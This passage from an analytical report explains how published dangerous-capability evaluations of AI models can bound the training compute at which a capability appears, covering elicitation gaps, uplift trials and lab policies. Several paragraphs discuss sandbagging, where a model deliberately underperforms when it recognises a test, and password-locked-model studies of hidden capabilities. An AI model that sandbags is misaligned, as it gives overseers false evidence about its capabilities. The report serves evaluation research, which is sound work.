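Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. For the expert campaign with rates of 90% and 10%, one failure divides the odds by 9, or log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Three independent failures would divide the odds by 729. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a published procedure.

The table applies the formula to a single failed campaign at several pairs of rates. The first two pairs are Kaur's.

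| Success rate on dangerous models (q₁) | Success rate on acceptable models (q₀) | Odds of danger fall by a factor of | Evidence in bits | Probability of danger after one failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 36% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.17 | 47% |

Five failures at the second row's rates yield 2.92 bits, less than one failure at the first row's rates. Laboratories that report only how often their attacks succeed therefore omit half of the information a reader needs.

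Repeated campaigns multiply the evidence only if their failures are independent. Suppose a method has a 90% detection rate because it always works on nine out of ten dangerous models and never on the tenth. A dangerous model then has a 10% chance of going undetected through five campaigns, the same as through one. If the failures were independent, the chance would be one in 100,000. Five teams with the same tools and ideas may be closer to the first case than to independence.

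A positive control can expose a weak test. Project Zero's retest showed that GPT-4 Turbo could complete buffer-overflow exploits and that Gemini 1.5 Pro could complete almost all of them, scoring 0.99 with 20 attempts in the new environment. Neither model completed a single exploit when Glazunov and Brand ran the original prompt, so that prompt's measured sensitivity for complete exploits was zero on these two controls.

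Testers can sometimes do the same for dangerous capabilities. Once a newer model has shown a capability, they can run an old evaluation on that model and see whether they would have found the capability. This may overestimate how likely the evaluation was to find it in the older model, though, because newer models' abilities may be easier to detect.

Positive controls are also biased towards capabilities that are easy to find. Testers know that a control has a capability only because some method has already drawn it out, so the controls can't include capabilities that no method has revealed. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A detection rate measured on controls that don't sandbag would be too high for models that do.

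### Experiments with planted capabilities

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by hiding a capability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the good answers without the password. Because they could measure each model's full performance by using the password, they could tell how much of it each method recovered. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

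Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used similar models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared models with and without hidden abilities, and the other had to tell them apart.

| What the testers used | How much hidden performance they recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | Unreliable | Taylor and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task | All of it, in every planted case | Taylor and colleagues |
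| Fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations | Nearly all on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but clearly less on explaining errors | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Often only part, however many answers they used | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations but a way to mark answers | Most of it on code and on explaining errors, but less on mathematics | Greenblatt and colleagues |

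On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single good demonstration, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, worked only if the model already succeeded sometimes. On mathematics, the locked models were right so rarely that there was little to reward.

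These results suggest using a much lower estimate of s for an evaluation without fine-tuning than for one in which testers train the model on the dangerous task itself. That training may be impossible for the most serious capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about new kinds of security flaw, for which no examples exist. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on demonstrations from subjects where they had not hidden the model's ability did little to restore its ability in subjects where they had. Testers who train a model on harmless substitutes for a weapons task may therefore miss what it can do on the real one.

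The planted capabilities in Greenblatt and colleagues' study may also have been easier to recover than natural ones, because the models had been trained to perform well on each task before the ability was hidden. In a small-scale experiment, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data if the model had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later. The right prompt could reveal the hidden abilities, so the experiments don't measure how often testers miss what a model could do with better tools. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models to estimate detection rates. A laboratory therefore can't take "every planted case" as a sensitivity of 100% and apply it to its own evaluation.

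### Testing against a particular attacker

To rule out misuse, testers may need to find only the capabilities that the people they are worried about could elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can in principle do this, provided that testers are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous capabilities. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, rather than what the model can do at its best.

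This standard makes a rule-out result much easier to defend. A laboratory can give its testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as versions of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. If skilled testers with those advantages fail for several weeks, an amateur with ordinary access and only a weekend to try will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, although they consider it extremely likely that current evaluations still miss important threats or draw out too little of a model's capability. They add that sophisticated groups may have little reason to put effort into using a model that does not significantly exceed human ability, because they could pursue their aims without it. This is less reassuring if the model lets those groups automate attacks at scale.

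The standard also shows when a test is too small for its purpose. Anthropic's question about Mythos 5.1 concerned a well-resourced team, which could easily spend more than $50 on tokens. A limit of a million tokens on the RNA task might be reasonable for judging what a lone amateur could do, but it is hard to justify for a team with a large budget.

Under this standard, each result applies only to the kind of actor the testers tried to match. The threshold compute T is lower for actors who are better at elicitation, because they can reach a dangerous level of capability with a smaller model. If testers match the resources of a small criminal group and fail with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, their result supports T > 10²⁶ FLOP for small criminal groups. A state intelligence agency might need only a tenth of that compute. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match such agencies,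 and information about what the agencies can do is classified.

Limits on attackers' time are also hard to guarantee. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or if the developer publishes them, attackers have nearly the same access as the testers. They can also keep working for years and use methods invented after the evaluation. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers reassess released models whenever new techniques appear.

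Limiting the attacker's resources doesn't help with harm that an AI system might cause by acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

### Whether newer training has narrowed the gap

Some AI safety researchers think that the gap between what models show and what they could do has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which brings out much of the ability that once took careful prompting to bring out. According to this argument, testers can roughly bound a model's hidden ability on messy real-world tasks by assuming it could do as well on them as on the tasks it was trained on. Much larger computing budgets would still help, perhaps as much as 6 to 12 months of further AI progress, but they would be expensive enough to be somewhat impractical.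 Barnett and Thiergart also say that future models may rely less on special tools, although they call this very uncertain.

McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same tools and prompts. With large budgets, the newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An evaluation with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate new models by more than it underestimated old ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not reached the model's limit.

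Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different budgets. Newer training may have closed much of the gap at the budgets developers use in training, while more capable models have become better at using far larger ones. If so, a modern model is less likely to fail a test just because of an awkward answer format, as GPT-4 Turbo did, but it could still fail because the testers stopped too early.

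The case for a narrower gap is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result quickly, as it often can in programming and many hacking tasks. Laboratory work with a pathogen may take weeks, and no program can check it. One researcher who thinks the overall gap has not grown still finds it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make current models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

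## What positive and "cannot rule out" results establish

A success that testers can repeat and check proves that a model can do the tested task, even if it later fails. But most published tests measure proxies for the harm people fear.

OpenAI reported unusually direct successes in September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how a new model, Astra, built a working attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened an HTML file, the attack escaped the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer and ran commands on the machine. Astra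 also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

An exploit either works or fails when someone runs it, so marking errors are unlikely. Benchmark scores are less certain because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had this worry when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws, which it could not have done by remembering published answers.

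OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because its definition refers to many systems and it describes successful attacks on a browser and an operating system. It doesn't state how many other systems it tried or how much the experts guided the model. If its judgement is right, the threshold compute T for this capability in OpenAI's line of models is no higher than Astra's training compute.

### When the test is easier than the harm

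No laboratory can ethically check whether a model's user could build and release a biological weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that testers can measure only parts of the process, such as knowledge, planning or performance on subtasks. A positive result can therefore correctly show that a model has the tested ability even if the model would not enable anyone to build and release a weapon.

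The test has its own compute threshold, T_test, the training compute at which a line of models first passes. If a model trained with compute C passes, then T_test ≤ C. The implication for T depends on whether the test is easier or harder than causing the harm.

| Difficulty of the test | What a success at C shows about T | What a failure at C shows about T, if the testers missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
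| Easier than the harm, so every dangerous model would pass | No bound | T > C |
| Harder than the harm, so only dangerous models would pass | T ≤ C | No bound |

With an easy test, a failure is more informative than a success, which reverses the usual asymmetry. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of 1.5, but a success raises them by a factor of only q₁/q₀, or 1.06.

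Ho and Berg (2025) reach a similar view of biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They examined what eight AI developers had published and found that benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they were close to perfect on most of them. Ho and Berg would take a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score highly ambiguous.

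They had more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in difficult laboratory procedures, often using images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. It also passed the marks the company had set for two long virology tasks. A model crosses CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. From these scores, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

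Sceptics give two main reasons why a model that scores highly might not help anyone make a weapon. Laboratory work requires manual skill that people learn by practice, and equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests hardly measure either, but they don't think this is conclusive. Expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

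Marking errors can also create false positives. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject others that might be valid. It plans to drop the test because it doubts the scores reflect whether the designs would work biologically.

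Some tests are not designed to confirm a danger. Anthropic describes its RNA design task as an early indicator of an ability that is necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences. Mythos 5.1 matched the best people in the American job market on this task, but Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The model's success supports no bound on T, although failure would have supported a lower bound if the ability is in fact necessary. Once every new model passes such a test, the results no longer help to estimate T.

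### When the claim is about helping people

Many thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help. One success proves little about uplift, because the person might have succeeded without the model. Testers therefore need a control group. A positive result is then a difference between groups, which can arise by chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials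 they needed.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI beforehand. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

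The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

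Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.0 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3.0. From a baseline of 6.6%, those odds ratios would raise the completion rate to about 12% and 17%. So the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the completion rate.

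With a 5% risk of a false alarm, finding no significant difference lowers the odds of an effect that size by a factor of only (1 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.5. For the larger effect, the factor is about 3.5. The AI group did slightly worse, which lowers the odds somewhat further.

Other measures tended to favor the AI group. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. An analysis that pooled the tasks, which the researchers added after the trial, estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

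The trial weakens the inference that models with high benchmark scores make novices capable, but it does not show that the scores were false alarms. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have got more help. The participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

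The opposite problem arises when most of the control group succeeds, which leaves AI little room to make a visible difference. This happened in a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and experts helped those who got stuck. Within two attempts, four of the five people with access to OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, as did three of the five with only the internet.

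Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. But if hardly anyone in either group finishes, a small trial can't detect a moderate benefit, as the trial by Hong and colleagues shows. The best task would be one that people rarely complete alone but often complete with AI, and researchers can't easily identify one before running the trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather record in detail how AI helps at each step than rely on tests of statistical significance.

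They also point to a large gap between describing an attack and carrying it out. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied only written plans, but on a much larger scale. Their team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 people with limited training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

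Gupta and colleagues separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed uplift. Two of their screening criteria were whether the model gave expert-level instruction and whether it gave practical technical instructions. To confirm what they call material uplift, they required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on the same measure for both plans written from scratch and revised plans.

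| Domain | Instruction rated expert-level or better (pass mark 10%) | Plans involving technical instructions from the model (pass mark 70%) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 97.8% | Not confirmed |
| Biological | 19% | 96.0% | Not confirmed |
| Radiological | 68% | 96.0% | Confirmed |
| Nuclear | 26% | 97.0% | Not confirmed |

The model passed both screening criteria in all four domains, but only its radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. The size of the scores did not set the radiological domain apart, since the chemical and radiological results were almost identical on expert-level instruction. Treating a pass as a positive result would have meant counting four dangerous capabilities instead of one.

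Gupta and colleagues neither confirmed nor ruled out uplift in the other three domains. Their requirements reduce the risk of false positives but make a real effect easier to miss. In the chemical domain, for example, the model improved some operational aspects of revised plans but not their technical quality. Even the radiological finding depends on experts' estimates of whether a plan would work, because nobody could carry one out.

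Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters, and a retest no longer found material uplift. Estimates of T should still use the original positive result, because the training compute had already been enough to produce the capability, and a developer working under a cap could leave the safeguards out.

### Results that neither show the capability nor rule it out

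Laboratories also publish indeterminate results, often when they announce stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use CBRN weapons. In the statement that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg thought existing tests provided no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they found the precaution largely justified.

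OpenAI used similar wording about Astra on 7 August 2026, reporting in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

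Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 and OpenAI's statement, made a year apart, used nearly the same words, but only OpenAI later reported the capability. Opus 4 was one of the models available to the AI group in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who found no significant benefit but could easily have missed a moderate one.

A "cannot rule out" result means that the testers' evidence does not settle whether the model has the capability. It therefore provides neither the upper bound on T that would follow if the model had the capability nor the lower bound that would follow if it lacked it. The result may still raise the probability that the model has the capability, since laboratories tend to use the phrase when a model's results have come close to what they consider dangerous.

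Adding safeguards doesn't turn a "cannot rule out" statement into a positive result, because a laboratory may add them even when it thinks the model is probably harmless. Suppose it considers leaving a dangerous model unprotected 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. It should then add safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. An outsider who counts the safeguards as a positive result could be treating a 5% chance as a certainty.

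The wording can be hard to interpret even within one document. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. From the tests themselves, Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1. A reader of the summary would record a positive result, but the details fit an indeterminate one better.

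Some negative verdicts are also close to indeterminate. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either, citing weaknesses that included a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

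*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that this kind of threshold favours negative verdicts. A laboratory needs evidence that a model is close to supporting the whole process of making a weapon to declare the threshold crossed, but only one missing or uncertain step to declare it not crossed. Pointing to a missing step is reasonable if the step is essential, because an attacker would fail without it. That reasoning is much weaker if the testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or they failed to elicit it.

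A saturated test can also leave the question open. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run political influence campaigns. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because recent models all do well on this test and the people they try to influence are simulated.

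### How the 2026 policies changed the published verdicts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under earlier versions of the policy, declaring a threshold crossed could require expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. Anthropic acknowledged that this gave it an incentive not to declare one crossed. When a company with such a policy publishes a finding that rules out a dangerous capability, the finding may partly reflect that incentive.

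Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and introduced regular Risk Reports on the company's models as a whole. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new approach as putting less emphasis on binary "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds. Anthropic now writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. This is sensible for managing risk, since the answer would not change what the company does, but it removes the verdict that outsiders need to estimate T.

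The definitions of the thresholds also changed, so a rule-out under one definition and a positive result under another don't bound the same T. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy's next threshold for AI research was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Version 3 replaced it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons.

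Anthropic also changed the basis for its AI research verdict. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests in its Claude Opus 4.6 report, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its employees' experience with the model and on internal measures, many of them confidential, of how much AI speeds up research. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

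By November, outside estimates were close to that threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI had accelerated research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If the threshold is a doubling, METR's range extends to both sides of it, so the result is indeterminate. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision not to declare the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2.

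Google DeepMind reports intermediate levels instead. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside analysis, the company found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level above it. If both findings are right, the model's training compute is at or above the T for the alert threshold and below the T for the critical level. In April 2026, the company also added Tracked Capability Levels, which, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but has not reached the critical level.

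More intermediate warning levels would make indeterminate results more useful. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes tying them to quantities that laboratories can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with AI or how often they have to correct the model. A laboratory could then report a clear positive result for a lower level even if the result for a higher level was still indeterminate. But the lower level would have its own T, and nobody should use it as the T for a working weapon.

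### What reports leave out

Gupta and colleagues cite research that found no model report met all the criteria of STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a test can help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains every omission. Anthropic ran a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon with Claude Opus 4. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that group's performance, which would be 125%. The threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, even though doing so would hardly have helped an attacker.

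Readers also need to know what result would have counted as positive. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but asks what number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without a cutoff set in advance, an outsider can see that the capability is growing but can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

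A laboratory that can't reach a clear verdict could publish its estimate of the probability that the model has the capability. "Cannot rule out" could mean 5% or 60%, and "does not cross" could mean the laboratory is nearly certain or only leaning that way. A probability would also separate the laboratory's view of the evidence from its view of how much caution the risk deserves.

The report should also state which model version the testers used and which safeguards were active. In most of Anthropic's expert tests of Mythos 5.1, participants used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final model, which slightly reduced its confidence in the verdict. Readers also need to know how the testers tried to elicit the capability, so they can judge how likely the testers were to miss it.

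In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biology evaluations. A missing report should count as missing data, not as a rule-out.

Finally, a result can't bound T unless readers know or can estimate the model's training compute. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra omit the figure. Gupta and colleagues ran one of the few controlled studies to confirm uplift, but they don't name the model they tested, so outsiders can't even estimate its compute.

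## Turning published results into intervals on the compute scale

An analyst can use a few rules to convert published results on a dangerous capability into intervals for the threshold compute T. The rules depend on assumptions about how developers train models, and many of the compute figures are rough.

### The coding rules

The analyst starts with one capability under one definition and sorts the tested models into lines, because developers can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. If an analyst pooled all developers, a negative result for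 an inefficient developer's model would seem to rule out the capability at a scale where an efficient developer's model might already have it.

Each evaluation then gets one row, which records four things:

- **Training compute**, as a base-10 logarithm. A model trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the value 25.5, and half a unit is half an order of magnitude.
- **Date**, both of training and of testing. The training date shows which training methods the developer had, and the test date shows which elicitation methods the testers had.
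- **Outcome**, which is positive, negative or indeterminate.
- **Elicitation effort**, including tools, fine-tuning, computing budget and working time. It doesn't move the ends of the interval, but it affects how far anyone should trust the lower one.

The lower end L is the largest training compute at which testers ruled the capability out, and the upper end U is the smallest at which they found it:

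L = max{C : negative result at C}, U = min{C : positive result at C}, so L < T ≤ U

Without a negative result, L is zero FLOP, or minus infinity on the logarithmic scale. Without a positive result, U is infinite. If one model has both a negative and a positive result, as GPT-4 Turbo did on Meta's exploitation tests, the positive result counts and the negative one does not set L.

### When a smaller model can do more than a larger one

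The lower end is valid only if more compute never removes a capability within a line. This monotonicity assumption is most plausible for models that share a training recipe (the same data and algorithms). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and examined three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with its own recipe. Within a generation, ten times as much compute added about 0.4 points on average. For comparison, GPT-5 scored about 0.9 points above GPT-4o.

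The assumption can fail when a developer changes its recipe. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, including coding. Suppose testers had found a hacking capability in GPT-5 but not in GPT-4.5. An analyst who put both models in the same line would get an interval whose lower end, set by GPT-4.5's compute, was above its upper end, set by GPT-5's. The ends would be reversed because OpenAI had found better ways to train a model after pre-training.

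A single developer's models may therefore belong to several lines. Mertens and colleagues found that even after accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. But strict grouping leaves few models in each line. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families with a common recipe, none of which was built to study dangerous capabilities. An analyst may have to accept looser lines and correct for changes in method.

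Monotonicity also has to hold for the specific capability, not just for general ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. If a developer shifted its training from biology to programming, its next model could be larger and better overall but worse at biology.

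When a line has a positive result at lower compute than a negative one, the most likely explanations are that the testers missed the capability in the larger model or that the recipe changed. The analyst should first check whether the models belong in separate lines. If they don't, the positive result sets the upper end of the interval, and the analyst should leave the contradictory negative out of the calculation of L. The analyst should still keep its row in the data, because it may help show how often testers miss the capability.

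### An invented data set

The data below are invented, and later examples reuse them. They cover nine evaluations of one capability in six lines of models. All compute figures are in log₁₀ FLOP. For now, we assume that the figures are exact and that every developer used up-to-date training methods.

| Line | Invented results | Interval if an indeterminate result gives no information | If it counts as positive | If it counts as negative |
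|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative at 24.5, positive at 25.5 | (24.5, 25.5] | Same | Same |
| 2 | Negative at 25.0, indeterminate at 25.5, positive at 26.0 | (25.0, 26.0] | (25.0, 25.5] | (25.5, 26.0] |
| 3 | Negative at 25.5 | (25.5, ∞) | Same | Same |
| 4 | Positive at 25.0 | (−∞, 25.0] | Same | Same |
| 5 | Negative at 26.0 | (26.0, ∞) | Same | Same |
| 6 | Indeterminate at 25.5 | (−∞, ∞) | (−∞, 25.5] | (25.5, ∞) |

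An indeterminate result establishes neither bound, so the default is to code it as no information. Someone who treats precautionary safeguards as confirmation would code it as positive, and someone who counts only confirmed capabilities would code it as negative. In Line 2, either choice halves the interval although the testers learned nothing more, and the two resulting intervals don't overlap. In Line 6, the choice creates a bound where there was none. Running the analysis all three ways shows how much the conclusion depends on the coding.

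T is at most 10²⁵ FLOP in Line 4 but above 10²⁶ in Line 5. Both intervals can be correct, because T differs between lines and the developer gap that Mertens and colleagues measured is wider than a factor of ten. Or Line 5's testers may have missed the capability. We can't tell from the intervals alone which explanation is right.

### Why lower bounds age and upper bounds don't

Better training methods lower T, so a newer model may have a capability that an older one trained with the same compute lacked. A positive result remains valid because repeating the training run with the old methods could still produce the capability. Better methods can only lower T further below the compute used in that run.

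If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a negative result at C from a model trained t years ago implies

T > C/gᵗ, or in logarithms, log₁₀ T > log₁₀ C − t × log₁₀ g

The upper bound T ≤ C needs no correction. Dividing it by gᵗ as well would tighten it, but the tighter bound would be only as reliable as the estimate of g. With several negatives of different ages, the analyst should correct each one before taking the largest value. If the compute required falls tenfold per year, a three-year-old negative at 25.5 drops to 22.5, so a new negative at 24.5 would set the lower end of the interval.

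*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the effect in chips. At g = 3, a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. That rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers, who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates vary widely:

- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and arrived at about 2.5. Half the weight went to the falling cost of running models, so the figure is only partly about training.
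- Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 from their capability scale.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, including post-training.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an overall expectation of about 20, although its own data analysis produced 16 to 60.

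The table applies these estimates to Line 3, supposing that the developer trained the model two years ago. The original lower bound was 25.5.

| Source | Yearly factor g | Range of g | Lower bound after two years | Lower bound across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.1 to 3.2 (the pooled estimates) | 24.7 | 24.5 to 25.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 23.9 | 22.1 to 25.5 |
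| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 23.5 | 22.1 to 24.9 |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 22.9 | 20.9 to 24.9 |

With the central estimates, Line 3's negative result now rules out thresholds up to somewhere between 10²²·⁹ and 10²⁴·⁷ FLOP. That range is wider than any closed interval in the invented data.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls after some model has reached it. Later developers can learn from the earlier model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. If no developer has yet reached a dangerous capability, nobody has this help, and a slower rate may be better for adjusting an old negative result to account for later algorithmic progress. Once one developer has the capability, the catch-up rate becomes relevant to all the others. Epoch AI's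 *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

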